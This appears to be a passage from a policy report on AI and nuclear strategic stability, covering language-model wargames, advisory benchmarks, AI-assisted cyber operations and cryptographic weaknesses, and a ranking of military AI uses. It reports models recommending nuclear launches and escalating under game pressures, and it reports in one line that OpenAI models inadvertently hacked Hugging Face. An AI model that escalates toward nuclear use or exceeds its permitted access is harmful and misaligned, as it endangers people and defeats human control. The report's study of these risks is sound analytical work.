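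At least one side used nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games, and three games reached all-out nuclear war. No player chose any of the eight concessions. The opponent de-escalated 25 per cent of the time after a nuclear-level action, which could be only a signal, and 18 per cent of the time after an actual nuclear strike.

The 95 per cent figure is easy to misread, and Common Dreams' *AI Opted to Use Nuclear Weapons 95% of the Time* (2026) did misread it. It is a share of games, and an average game had about 31 moves. If each move had a 9 per cent chance of being a nuclear strike, independently of the others, then

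1 − 0.91³¹ ≈ 95 per cent

of games would contain at least one. An online critique, *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, points out that even the most aggressive model chose nuclear strikes or anything more severe in at most 11 per cent of its moves.

The critique focuses on a rule about accidents. When a player chose a nuclear-level action, even just a signal, there was a 5 to 15 per cent chance that the game would replace it with an action one to three steps more severe. Accidents never made an action milder. There were 46 of them, and they caused two of the three all-out wars, both times after GPT-5.2 had chosen something less extreme.

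Other rules also rewarded escalation. The side that acted more forcefully gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. The rules counted lost territory and forces but not civilian deaths. A threat against cities had its full effect only after someone had used a nuclear weapon, which gave players a reason to use one. The game had no negotiated ending, so a player who conceded could only lose territory. The players didn't see the numbers behind these rules, but they saw the results of every turn.

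Gemini made the only deliberate all-out launch, in a scenario where Payne had told the players that the opponent was preparing to launch and that whoever struck first would probably survive. Schelling's condition for waiting, p < 1 − h, is far from met in that scenario. If p is 0.8 and h is 0.9, for instance, p is well above the threshold of 0.1, so attacking is the better choice under the formula. Human players might have launched too, but nobody has tested them with the same briefing.

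Payne's strongest reply is that the models behaved very differently under the same rules. In one scenario, GPT-5.2 played itself for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling, even though one side was slowly losing territory. So the differences between models are better evidence than the overall rate of nuclear use.

GPT-5.2 also escalated further when a game had a deadline. Its typical peak rose from deploying nuclear weapons to threatening cities, and it won six of eight games, whereas it had lost all four of its open-ended games against the other models. The deadline may not be the only cause, since some of those scenarios also threatened the state's survival, and Payne accepts that the two are hard to separate. Either way, a model that seems restrained in a test without these pressures may not stay restrained in a crisis.

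### One model, very different answers

Two experiments published in August 2026 asked models for advice instead of having them play leaders. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) told nine models to advise an imaginary country that could destroy a defenceless opponent without risk of retaliation. Touchent presented the task as a game because several models refused to answer direct questions about nuclear use. Launching always won the game, and the instructions mentioned an expectation of victory but not civilians.

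When its side was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended a launch in 40 per cent of English runs and none of the Japanese ones. In a further test, Touchent added an instruction to the English prompt specifying which language to reason in. Telling the model to reason in English raised the rate from 40 to 93 per cent, while telling it to reason in Japanese resulted in a rate of 37 per cent. Five of the nine models recommended launching in most runs whatever the language.

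Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, ran a much larger and more realistic test. Specialists at CSIS and Scale AI, a company that has itself worked on military decision software, wrote 151 scenarios and tested eight models on 9,514 versions of them, five times each. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, the models could recommend not escalating, or threatening or using conventional or nuclear force. Every model recommended nuclear use in under 2 per cent of its answers, but nuclear threats were far more common, at up to 22 per cent.

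GPT-5.2 took part in all three studies, which makes the effect of the set-up easy to see.

| Test | GPT-5.2's task | How often it chose nuclear use |
|---|---|---|
| Payne, open-ended | Lead a state for up to 40 turns | In 1 of 6 games |
| Payne, with a deadline | Lead a state that must be ahead by a fixed turn | In all 8 games |
| Touchent | Advise a state that can win by launching, with no retaliation | In 93–100% of answers |
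| Jensen and colleagues | Recommend a response in a crisis written by specialists | In under 2% of answers |

Touchent's result and Jensen and colleagues' are not strictly comparable, because one is a share of games and the other a share of answers, but the gap between them is far too large for that difference to explain. This evidence does not justify describing GPT-5.2 as either peaceful or warlike.

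Models' choices also vary with the country involved. In Jensen and colleagues' test, models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons 31 per cent of the time when advising North Korea and 10 per cent when advising the United States. Some of this difference may be sensible, since countries have different nuclear doctrines. But Elbaum and Panter report that in an earlier test by Jensen and others, models acted most aggressively as the United States or Britain, so which countries prompt more aggression may depend on the test.

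A model can give different answers even to an identical question. All five runs agreed on only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts, and on 24 per cent a model gave both nuclear and non-nuclear recommendations. An officer who has already made up their mind may be tempted to repeat a question until the model agrees, then show the leader only that answer. If a model recommends a nuclear threat one time in five, the officer has a 67 per cent chance of getting that recommendation within five tries and an 89 per cent chance within ten.

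A fixed set of answer choices can also exclude better advice. When Jensen and colleagues added "None of the above" to a sample of questions, models selected it in 12 of 64 answers about escalation and 14 of 24 about arms control. In all of those 14 arms-control answers, the models recommended conditional cooperation. The original questions had offered only cooperating or refusing.

### Playing a leader and advising one

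Rivera and colleagues distinguish a model that acts on its own authority from one that advises a person. In their games and Payne's, the models acted on their own, and nobody could reject a bad move. When a model only advises, a person decides whether to follow its recommendation. That person may have other information, other advisers and a strong desire not to be responsible for a nuclear war. Payne suggests that part of human restraint about nuclear weapons may come from fear, which models lack. A leader who feels that fear might still be careful when advised by a model.

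Touchent's results show that calling a model an adviser doesn't make its recommendations cautious. But a model acting as an adviser won't necessarily encourage its user's worst idea. *Getting out of the Big-Muddy* (2025) describes a model that advised on 2,000 imaginary business investments. In 500 cases where a project was failing and an executive proposed putting in more money, the model never agreed. Business decisions are very different from military ones, but this is some evidence against the fear that a model will simply flatter its user.

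Using models to predict an opponent's actions may be more dangerous than using them to recommend actions, because a leader can reject a recommendation and still believe the forecast behind it. In Payne's games, the models predicted the other side's action fairly closely 51 to 66 per cent of the time and badly underestimated it in 6 to 11 per cent of forecasts. If the errors were independent, those rates would give a 46 to 69 per cent chance of at least one bad underestimate over ten turns. In one game, Claude was well ahead with one turn left and interpreted GPT-5.2's restraint as weakness. GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic nuclear strike and won. The models were forecasting only other models' actions, so their accuracy against human leaders could be better or worse.

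None of these experiments measured whether a model's advice changes a person's decisions. An uplift study could measure this by comparing how much force experienced officials choose in the same crisis, and how long they take, with and without a model. Jensen and colleagues call for similar research. They also call for experts to answer their scenarios, since without a human baseline nobody can tell whether a given rate of nuclear threats is unusual. The study should also use the system that officers would have, because its documents, tools and standing instructions may change what the model recommends.

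### Could a model slow a crisis down?

A good AI adviser could give leaders more choices. Lamparth and colleagues, who are otherwise wary, note that wargames with people are expensive and infrequent, whereas models could run them on a huge scale. States could then test more ways to deter an opponent or avoid inadvertent escalation. A staff that had spent a year doing this would enter a crisis with several ways to end it already written down.

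During the crisis, a model could argue against the favoured option, look for a harmless explanation of the opponent's move, or draft a private message offering both sides a way to stop. If drafting takes ten minutes instead of three hours, the staff can spend the time saved on checking, but a commander who fears the opponent will act first will probably use it to act sooner.

*Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident* suggests using AI as a check that could question or veto an escalation but never start one. This resembles the rule that warning software may cast doubt on an alarm but not raise one. But a model that always recommends restraint will sometimes be wrong, and an opponent who knows about it may push harder. In Payne's open-ended games, the other models exploited GPT-5.2's restraint in this way.

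### Grading the use

| Job | Stage in December 2026 | Possible effect on strategic stability |
|---|---|---|
| Summarising events for a staff | Routine use at scale | Small, unless leaders depend on the summary in a nuclear crisis |
| Drafting and testing plans in peacetime | Operational use | Small, because staff have time to reject mistakes |
| Predicting an opponent or ranking responses during a conflict | Possibly operational, extent unknown | Moderate to large if the opponent has nuclear weapons |
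| Advising a national leader on nuclear threats or use | No confirmed use, though the software exists | Very large |

Advice on war and peace is therefore near-term in the sense that it needs no new technology, and an aide with an account could already ask for it. Its strategic effect depends on how close the model is to the decision and how long the leader has to think. Suppose a model makes a dangerous recommendation in 10 per cent of crises. If a leader with a day to decide follows one in ten of these recommendations, the model's advice leads to a dangerous act in 1 per cent of crises. If a leader with ten minutes follows half of them, the figure is 5 per cent. Automation bias raises these figures, though military training may reduce the effect.

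Two sides that use similar models may also be more likely to misread a crisis at the same time. Suppose each side's model has a 10 per cent chance of mistaking a limited strike for the start of a disarming attack. If the errors are independent, both sides make the mistake 1 per cent of the time. If the models tend to err in the same situations, that figure could be nearly 10 per cent, and when both sides are wrong, neither government is calm enough to correct the other. Payne's games don't settle whether similar models are dangerous together. The only game Claude played against itself ended in a knockout in seven turns, while the only one GPT-5.2 played against itself lasted all 40.

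The grade should rise if an inquiry finds that leaders received model-ranked options in a real confrontation between nuclear powers, or if armed forces shorten their timetable for decisions because a model can draft faster. It should also rise if officials in a controlled experiment choose more force with a model's help than without it. It should fall if the model's help leads them to take longer and consider more ways out. It should also fall if staffs are required to show leaders every run, including those with conflicting results, and still do so under pressure.

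## Cyber operations against military networks

In a cyber operation, people or programs break into an opponent's computers to steal information, change it or stop the machines from working. AI has made it much faster and cheaper to find the flaws that let them in, and it also helps defenders fix those flaws. AI-assisted intrusion is clearly near-term. There is no public case of AI disabling a nuclear command network, so the argument that such intrusions could change strategic stability rests mostly on inference.

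### What AI changes

All large programs contain mistakes, and some of these let an outsider do things the owner never intended. Finding one can take a specialist weeks of reading code, whereas a model can read all of it and keep trying. In August 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and more than 100 other companies warned in an open letter that organisations had only months to prepare, because AI was making sophisticated attacks cheaper (Axios, *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning*, 2026). The companies have a motive to exaggerate, but intelligence agencies from the Five Eyes alliance (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) had already given a similar timeline in June. They mentioned national defence among the things at risk, according to NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn*.

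AI also lets a small team run more operations at once. MINT Lab's literature review, *AI in War and by the Military*, cites Dubber and Lazar's argument that AI already supports every stage of a cyber attack, so engineers need only join the parts together to build a fully autonomous attacker. Unlike a drone, such an attacker could copy itself across many machines and rebuild itself after a partial clean-up. The review also describes a 2025 test in which Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash passed only 16 per cent of 50 cyber challenges, but that result is badly out of date. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that in September 2026 OpenAI announced that its Astra model had reached a "critical" cybersecurity threshold, and at first limited the model's strongest capabilities to trusted testers.

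The effect on repair is harder to judge. On average,

flaws an attacker can use at any time = usable flaws found per month × months each stays open.

An attacker who finds two vulnerabilities a month, each of which stays open for a year, has 24 available at any time. If AI raises the rate to ten a month, the defender has to fix each one within about ten weeks to keep the total at 24. A website owner can do that easily, but a navy whose submarines are at sea for months may not be able to.

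### The PHP repairs

The best public evidence on this race comes from civilian software. On 21 October 2026 the maintainers of PHP, a programming language that runs some 70 per cent of websites, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws that could let a stranger run code on a server (The PHP Foundation, *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security*, 2026). The flaws were more than a decade old. *PHP had a rough week for security* (Whittaker, 2026) recounts that researchers had noticed several worrying bugs in 2024, but nobody fixed them because they seemed impossible to exploit. In 2026 another team used AI to build attacks that worked.

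In this case, AI found mistakes faster and also turned bugs that experts had dismissed into usable weapons. Any armed force with a list of known bugs it considers harmless should probably review it.

Defenders came out ahead, but only narrowly. According to OpenAI, advanced AI found the flaws before attackers did (Constantin (2026), in *PHP2Shell*). Yet several security companies saw attempts to exploit them before the fixes came out (Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Patches Land as First Exploitation Attempts Hit Sensors*). Whittaker judges that the fixes largely averted a wave of mass hacks. In November the maintainers had to release seven more critical fixes, one because an October repair was incomplete (Arghire (2026), in *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*).

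The number of people available to do the work limits how quickly flaws can be repaired. Barron (2026), in *Welcoming Daniel Scherzer to the Ecosystem Security Team*, describes an influx of reports from people using AI tools. Sorting and reviewing them took so much time that the foundation brought in another engineer, and many did not concern security flaws in the strict sense. A military office that maintains a rare system may have only a handful of people who understand it, and hiring more could take years.

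### Weaknesses in cryptography now in use

Military networks rely on cryptography to keep messages secret and to prove who sent them. If North could break the encryption, it could read South's orders. If it could defeat the checks on who sent a message, it might forge an order or a software update, which would be worse.

On 2 December 2026 the NSA, the American agency that conducts electronic spying and protects classified networks, announced jointly with two other US agencies that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some cryptography in use. The agencies said the discoveries did not create "an immediate and widespread threat". Three days later Anthropic and OpenAI published their own statement. According to Anthropic (2026), researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses in the underlying mathematics while testing unreleased models. The companies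 are moving their own systems to newer cryptography by the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now.

The companies named no algorithms and are withholding their methods and the dates of the discoveries. They say the findings don't affect the American post-quantum standards, which use different mathematics that should also resist a future quantum computer. They also say the findings are unrelated to research on those standards that Anthropic had published a few days earlier, though many readers had confused the two.

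Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has confirmed part of this. Its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, told journalists that the discovery was new and valid, and that the agency had learned of it through classified channels. He saw no immediate threat and expected any exploitation to remain "the domain of national security" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). That should reassure bank customers more than operators of military networks. The US standards agency, NIST (2026), remains confident in the post-quantum standards but wants organisations to adopt them faster.

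Experts told Geller (2026), in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, that there was no evidence AI had cracked modern encryption. They spoke two days before the companies' statement, so their claim now needs qualifying. Weaknesses exist, but nobody has publicly shown that anyone can use them to read or forge a message.

It is even less clear whether the weaknesses affect military networks. The NSA urged operators of classified and military systems to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum methods. But Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, point out that none of the older methods the agency wants removed is approved for national security systems, and that its guidance doesn't describe any of them as broken. There is therefore no public sign that the networks carrying nuclear orders are exposed.

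The trend is more worrying than any single finding. In July, Anthropic announced that a model had helped its researchers weaken a proposed signature scheme and attack a simplified version of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher. Neither result affected systems in use, but by December the announcements concerned cryptography that people rely on every day.

Armed forces will be slow to replace their encryption. New American national security systems must use quantum-resistant algorithms from 1 January 2027, but operators also have to deal with equipment that can't be patched, according to *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026). New encryption also can't protect old messages, and the NSA warns that adversaries are already storing encrypted traffic, according to *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems* (DiMolfetta,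 2026). Some messages, such as an order to move a launcher, are worthless within days, but a description of how a command network fits together might be useful for decades.

### How an intrusion could start a crisis

A cyber attack on warning or command networks could weaken a country's ability to retaliate without damaging its missiles. The attacker could also feed leaders false information. Shanahan warns that adversaries could fake recordings of political or military leaders during a crisis, or manipulate the signs analysts watch for warning of an attack. He adds that a very large number of ordinary military networks feed into the nuclear ones or could connect to them, so an attacker might not have to break into a nuclear system.

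Spying can cause nearly as much alarm as sabotage, because both begin with the same access. If South's engineers find an intruder's program in a warning network, they may be able to tell that it has been copying files, but not what North might instruct it to do later. North may only want to know whether South has raised its alert level, and the answer might even reassure North.

More operations make this kind of discovery more likely, especially where conventional and nuclear forces share networks. Suppose each intrusion into South's military has a 1 per cent chance of being found somewhere that South considers nuclear. The chance of at least one such discovery is about 5 per cent with five intrusions and 39 per cent with 50.

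Some intrusions may be accidental. In July 2026, OpenAI's models inadvertently hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). If North's software accidentally broke into South's command network, North could truthfully deny ordering the intrusion, but South would have little reason to believe the denial.

### A secret that can't deter

*Thermonuclear Cyberwar* (Gartzke and Lindsay, 2017) argues that secret access to an adversary's network is useful in a war but can't deter one. A missile can deter because a state can show it to an adversary and still have a working missile afterwards. But a state can't prove it has secret access to a network without helping the adversary find the way in, which the adversary will then close.

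A bargaining example shows the danger. North and South dispute a strait worth 100 points, which they could share. Each would lose 10 points by fighting, whoever wins. North has a 40 per cent chance of winning if South's command network works. But North has secretly found a way to disrupt the network, and now puts its chance at 80 per cent. Each side will accept any deal at least as good as what it expects from fighting, which is its chance of winning times 100, minus 10.

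| What they believe | Least North accepts | Least South accepts | Total | Deal possible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both know the network is secure | 30 | 50 | 80 | Yes |
| Both know North can disrupt it | 70 | 10 | 80 | Yes |
| Only North knows | 70 | 50 | 120 | No |

A peaceful deal exists when the network is safe or when both sides know it is unsafe. It disappears only when one side knows the network is unsafe and the other doesn't. In the last row, South refuses to give way not out of recklessness but because, as far as it knows, it is the stronger side.

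North could tell South the truth, but South would then repair the network, and North's best possible outcome would fall to 50 points. If North made the claim without proof, South would probably think North was bluffing.

Each side would lose far more than 10 points in a nuclear war. If each side would lose at least 20 points by fighting, a deal becomes possible again even in the last row, so fear of nuclear war protects both sides from this mistake. But a hidden way into South's command network might persuade North that it would lose little in the war, because South's order to retaliate would never arrive.

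AI probably makes secret access to an adversary's military networks more common, and may also make it shorter-lived. Suppose one state, North, has access with a 95 per cent chance of surviving each month, and so an 86 per cent chance of lasting through a three-month crisis. If AI-assisted repair cuts the monthly chance to 70 per cent, the three-month chance falls to 34 per cent. North's planners could no longer base a war plan on the access, which is good for stability. But if they still have it when a crisis begins, they have a reason to use it quickly, before they lose it.

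The December cryptography announcements are an intermediate case, since the US government has revealed that weaknesses exist but not where they are. Rivals now have a reason to replace their own cryptography, which would make the secret less useful to American spies. Until they finish, they also have reason to wonder whether Washington can read their messages. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian 2026) argues that the US government's process for deciding whether to keep a flaw secret or get it fixed is biased. It also cites a Reuters report that the NSA has already halted the labs' AI cryptography research. Anthropic and OpenAI maintain that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making the same discoveries.

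### How strong are the defences?

Isolation protects some military computers, because a program that can break into thousands of websites can't simply reach a machine with no outside connection. AI models have also seen little code from decades-old military systems. But isolated machines still need replacement parts and new software from outside, and old ones can be very hard to repair. Britain's cyber agency sees a related problem in civilian organisations. NCSC's *Cyber chief* blames "tech on the cheap" for longstanding weaknesses that AI can now expose, and the agency expects AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years.

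Having several channels helps more, provided they are different. If South can send a launch order in five independent ways and North has a 90 per cent chance of blocking each, North has only a 59 per cent chance of blocking all five. That leaves a 41 per cent chance that an order gets through and North faces nuclear retaliation. But if all five channels run the same flawed software, North's chance of blocking them all could be close to 90 per cent. Searching for flaws also yields the most when software is shared, as the PHP case shows.

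North also can't rehearse against the real network, so its 80 per cent in the bargaining example would be an estimate, probably from the people who built the access, who may overrate it. That uncertainty may discourage a deliberate first strike, but it does much less to prevent a war that starts because an overconfident government demanded too much.

Defenders have the same AI tools as attackers and some advantages in using them. They have the complete code and permission to test it, and they can look for flaws in peacetime, as Lin suggested for command networks. They still need people to check and install each repair. A large nuclear power with varied communication channels and a well-run repair programme may well gain more from AI than its attackers do, but a small one that relies on a single network and a few engineers probably won't.

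### Grading the use

| Use | Stage in December 2026 | Possible effect on strategic stability | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding software flaws | Routine use at scale by civilians, probably operational in armed forces | Small by itself | Public evidence for civilians, inference for armed forces |
| Ordinary intrusion into military or government networks | Operational use, extent unknown | Usually small, larger if it disables conventional forces or strays into nuclear networks | Official warnings and civilian cases, with military use inferred |
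| Breaking cryptography in use | Demonstration by AI companies, military use unknown | Anything from small to very large, depending on the algorithm | Official confirmation that weaknesses exist, nothing on exploitation |
| Disrupting nuclear warning or command | No public case, anywhere from paper to operational | Very large | Inference |

The range in the last row is wide because a successful intrusion would leave hardly any public evidence. The lower strategic grade for ordinary intrusion applies only while the intruder stays out of nuclear networks. An operator who breaks into a supplier's network to read about lorry parts may find that the supplier also maintains a missile-warning radar. The operator might decide within a few minutes to go further, and might need no new software to do so.

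## Ranking the uses and checking the ranking

No government has confirmed the military uses of AI that could change strategic stability most, such as software for judging whether a nuclear attack is under way. Most uses in routine service matter much less. The uses that need attention soonest fall between these two groups. The main ones are the search for mobile launchers and very fast conventional targeting, because both are near-term and could frighten a nuclear power. This ranking depends on how an analyst combines the tests.

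### How to combine the tests

Suppose North wants to destroy South's mobile launchers, and an analyst grades four conditions from 0 (absent) to 3 (fully met). Software can recognise a launcher (3), commanders can approve a strike in time (3), and the missiles are accurate enough (3), but sensors can't see the launchers' hiding places (0). North can't hit a launcher it never sees, so the effect is nil, even though the average grade of 2.25 looks like a serious threat. When an effect needs several conditions at once, the weakest condition limits it, so the lowest grade is a better measure than the average.

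The lowest grade is only an upper limit on the chance that all the conditions hold. If four independent conditions each hold 80 per cent of the time, all four will hold at once only 41 per cent of the time.

Many uses can affect stability by more than one route, and any one of them is enough. The rule is therefore

strategic grade = the highest result among the routes, where each route's result is the lowest grade among its conditions.

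The engineering logic doesn't apply to a rival's fear, because the software doesn't have to work to cause it. South only has to believe that it works, have forces that would be in danger if it did, and have a risky response available, such as raising its alert level. If those conditions get 2, 3 and 3, the launcher search gets a grade of 2 because of fear, even though the sensors still get 0. As Davis wrote in 2019, the mere perception of an imbalance that favours striking first can lead to miscalculation and arms racing.

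A high grade for fear also needs evidence, or an analyst could give one to any use of AI by imagining a nervous rival. DW's *Could Chinese AI threaten Western submarines?* (2025) reported a Chinese claim of a 95 per cent detection rate and asked whether it was a real threat or a bluff. Unless the US Navy changes its patrols or spending in response, that system should get a low grade for fear.

Any one of Lin's six marks of lower risk makes a use somewhat safer, whereas the conditions for a disarming strike matter only in combination.

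### The uses in one table

The grades below are estimates of how much each use could affect stability among large nuclear powers by the end of 2029, assuming an armed force has the software in service. A grade of 3 means a very large effect, 2 moderate to large, 1 small and 0 none. Confidence refers to the strategic grade, not the stage.

| Use | Stage in December 2026 | Main route | Limiting factor | Direction | Grade | Confidence |
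|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordering a nuclear launch without a person | No known use | Accidental launch | Leaders' wish to keep control | Mostly destabilising | 3 | High |
| Judging whether an attack is under way | No confirmed use | False warning, less time | No data from real attacks | Either | 3 | Medium |
| Advising a leader on nuclear use | No confirmed use | Pressure to escalate | Whether the leader follows the advice | Either | 3 | Low |
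| Disrupting nuclear warning or command | No public case | Lost orders, alarm on discovery | Varied, separate channels | Destabilising | 3 | Low |
| Breaking cryptography in use | Demonstration by companies, military use unknown | Exposed or forged orders | Which algorithms are weak | Mostly destabilising | 1–3 | Low |
| Detecting missile launches | Partly automated, machine learning unconfirmed | False or missed warning | Too few real examples | Either | 2 | Medium |
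| Routing and protecting nuclear messages | Network security work under way | Orders lost or secured | Old equipment | Mostly stabilising | 2 | Low |
| Planning nuclear strikes | Unconfirmed | Hidden errors, better counterforce | Time to check the plan | Either | 2 | Low |
| Searching for mobile launchers | Funded programme, possibly operational | Exposed forces, fear | Gaps in satellite coverage | Destabilising | 2 | Medium |
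| Tracking and intercepting missiles | Role of AI unconfirmed | Weaker retaliation, fear | Number of interceptors | Mostly destabilising | 2 | Medium |
| Hitting parked nuclear bombers with drones | Operational use | Lost retaliatory forces | Getting drones near the base | Destabilising | 2 | Medium |
| Detecting, ranking and striking conventional targets | Operational to routine use | Fast attack that resembles a disarming one | Supply of weapons | Mostly destabilising | 2 | Medium |
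| Agents that propose targets continuously | Funded programme, possibly operational | Faster attack, less review | Human supervision | Mostly destabilising | 2 | Low |
| Predicting an opponent or ranking responses | Possibly operational | Misread intentions | Accuracy about real leaders | Either | 2 | Low |
| Drones that choose their own targets | Operational use, extent unknown | Clashes without a human decision | Recognition in unfamiliar places | Destabilising | 2 | Low |
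| Poseidon | Prototype | Accident or lost link | Communication under water | Mostly destabilising | 2 | Low |
| Large undersea vehicles | Prototype | Mined submarine bases | Energy and communication | Mostly destabilising | 2 | Low |
| China's undersea sensor network | Prototype | Conventional balance around Taiwan | Merging the data | Either | 2 | Low |
| Finding missile submarines by sonar | Funded programme, possibly operational | Exposed forces | Detection range | Destabilising | 1 | Medium |
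| Coordinated drone swarms | Prototype, some claims of combat use | Sudden mass attack | Coordination under jamming | Destabilising | 1 | Low |
| Uncrewed combat jets | Prototype | Conventional air power | Cost and numbers | Either | 1 | Medium |
| Drone navigation and homing | Routine use at scale | Conventional balance over months | Small warheads, countermeasures | Either | 1 | Medium |
| Finding software flaws | Routine for civilians, probably operational in armed forces | More intrusions, faster repairs | Speed of repair | Either | 1 | Medium |
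| Ordinary intrusion | Operational use, extent unknown | Straying into nuclear networks | Isolation of those networks | Mostly destabilising | 1 | Low |
| Predicting part failures | Operational on some aircraft, nuclear use unconfirmed | Balance of power over years | Spare parts | Either | 1 | Medium |
| Planning transport and stocks | Operational use | Balance of power over years | Data from units | Either | 1 | Medium |
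| Summarising events and drafting conventional plans | Operational to routine use | Errors that reach leaders | Time to check | Either | 1 | Medium |
| Deciding how secret a document is | Prototype | Leaked hiding places | Human checks | Destabilising if wrong | 1 | Medium |
| Office drafting | Routine use at scale | None | Not applicable | None | 0 | High |

The stage and the grade should be kept separate. Multiplying them into one priority number would give a machine that orders launches a score of zero, because nobody is known to have one, and governments would ignore it until somebody did. A small analytical staff would do better to work on the uses graded 2 that are already in service and check regularly on those graded 3.

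### Two changed assumptions

The ranking could change if AI sped up weapons research enough to make satellites, missiles and interceptors much cheaper. It could also change if the opponent had a small arsenal, say 30 mobile launchers and no missile submarines at sea.

| Use | Baseline | Faster weapons research | Smaller opposing arsenal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searching for mobile launchers | 2 | 3 | 3 |
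| Tracking and intercepting missiles | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Finding missile submarines | 1 | 2 | Not needed |
| Hitting parked nuclear forces with drones | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Striking conventional targets very fast | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Judging whether an attack is under way | 3 | 3, possibly more reliable | 3, probably sooner |

With faster research, the search for launchers moves up the ranking because cheap radar satellites would close the gaps in coverage. Submarine detection moves up mainly because of the fear it would cause, since cheaper satellites wouldn't make it easier to detect submarines through seawater. If launcher detection, precision strike and missile defence all rose to 3 while submarine detection stayed at 1, a disarming strike on Russia or the United States would still score 1.

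Faster progress need not make every use more dangerous. Horowitz argues that it could make accidents with warning software less likely because the software would mature sooner. Slow progress would also limit accidents, in his view, because armed forces would not field the software at all. He sees the greatest risk at a moderate pace, when there is enough enthusiasm to deploy a system that still has serious faults. For surveillance, the slower the progress, the safer.

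A smaller arsenal changes the ranking more, because the attacker no longer has to find submarines, which is the hardest problem. It has to find only a few dozen launchers, and a missile defence that could not stop a large retaliation might stop two or three missiles. A fast conventional campaign also ranks higher, since it could destroy much of a small country's command network in a day. Using AI to judge attacks keeps its grade but may enter service sooner, because a government that fears for its weapons has more reason to automate.

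Small forces that do have submarines are harder to grade. Sanchez finds no meaningful near-term threat to submarine forces that are "currently survivable". That finding doesn't cover navies whose boats are already noisy or easy to follow from port. For them, a modest improvement in sonar processing could be a meaningful threat.

Maintenance, transport planning and office work keep the same rank under either assumption, so their ranks are more reliable than that of any use graded 2.

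### Davis's forecast, seven years on

In October 2019, Zachary Davis of the Lawrence Livermore nuclear weapons laboratory published a forecast based on similar questions, which gives some idea of how far to trust the method. He called an action strategic if it was "extraordinarily consequential" and could shift the balance of power, and he was thinking mainly of major conflict between great powers.

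Davis first set aside work with a close civilian equivalent, such as logistics and transport, where AI was already in use. He then divided the warfighting uses into those that mainly affect how forces fight, at the tactical or operational level, and those that also have strategic effects. He acknowledged that tactical or operational events could have strategic effects too.

| Item | Davis's class | What he expected | Record to December 2026 | Mark |
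|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting surveillance data | Tactical | A natural fit, with vast implications | Maven in every regional combatant command | Right |
| Autonomous vehicles and swarms | Tactical | A revolution in warfare, with complex formations "eventually" | Homing drones routine, true swarms still prototypes | Right on vehicles, open on swarms |
| Simulation and wargames | Tactical | Gradual gains, harmless unless results mislead decision-makers | Language models play leaders and give erratic advice | Right, but the exception has grown |
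| Intelligence analysis | Tactical | Better-informed decisions, which help stability | Wide use, no public proof of better decisions | Right on use, benefit unproven |
| Linked surveillance across land, sea, air, space and cyberspace | Strategic | Great value, but no way yet to join the systems | One platform joins many sources, though not supply data | Too cautious about conventional use |
| Precision targeting of strategic assets | Strategic | Possible disruption of deterrence | No public evidence of a disarming capability | Open |
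| Missile defence | Strategic | Better tracking and recognition of warheads | No defence against a large retaliation | Open |
| Cyber operations | Strategic | Equal help to attack and defence | AI finds flaws for both, no public nuclear case | Mostly right |

He also predicted that widespread AI-supported surveillance would likely affect regional stability in Asia and Europe within five to ten years, between late 2024 and late 2029. He thought it would at first help the United States and its allies against the missiles and air defences that Russia and China use to keep American forces at a distance.

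Events in Europe support part of this forecast. AI-guided drones became common in Ukraine in 2025 and 2026, within his forecast period, and have started to affect the course of the war. But the change came more from cheap attack drones than from the surveillance networks he had in mind, and Ukraine is not a US treaty ally. Asia has had no comparable test. The forecast deserves half credit so far, with three years left to run.

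He predicted well which uses would arrive early, but his judgment of which would matter most can't yet be checked, because three of his four strategic items depend on events that have not happened or that governments would hide. The table above will probably have the same limitation. Its stages will be easy to check in 2029, but many of its strategic grades will still be hard to check.

### Errors that recur

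Davis put "autonomous vehicles", a technology, in the tactical class, so Ukraine's 2025 attack on Russia's bombers would count as tactical even though it destroyed aircraft that can carry nuclear weapons. Diplomats have a similar problem. Governments long discussed military AI through the narrower subject of autonomous weapons, but SIPRI notes that since 2023 they have given more attention to AI in the military domain as a whole. A negotiation that broad has to cover both truck parts and missile warning.

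People also confuse visibility with importance, paying attention to swarms on television or headlines about the number of user accounts. At the conference where officials announced that Maven had passed 100,000 users, one of them, James Mazol, named secure computing power as one of the Pentagon's biggest challenges. Harper reports that, according to Mazol, the department can't train a model on classified data in commercial data centres. Construction of government-owned data centres may therefore be a better indicator of future targeting software than growth in user accounts.

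Davis dealt with countermeasures better than most. He expected camouflage, hardening and deliberately corrupted data, and doubted that any country would keep its advantage for long. Forecasts based on a single success rate usually leave all of this out. Even if the Chinese claim were true and each of five submarines had a 95 per cent chance of being detected, an attacker would find all five only 77 per cent of the time, assuming the defender used no decoys.

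Many small gains are easy to overlook because no single one looks strategic. If ten improvements each raised the number of useful strikes by 7 per cent, the total would almost double. Davis thought that tactical uses might together become a strategic "game changer", particularly against missile batteries in Europe and Asia. Gains could plausibly combine in this way in the Maven Smart System, because it now also supports logistics, readiness and budgeting (Edwards, 2026, *Cameron Stanley*).

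The gains multiply only if they affect different parts of the same job and nothing else runs short. With that caveat, it makes sense to give a group of uses its own grade. Supply planning, maintenance, targeting and homing drones might together deserve a 2 for their effect on a long war, although three of the four separately get a 1.

### Signs that should trigger a new assessment

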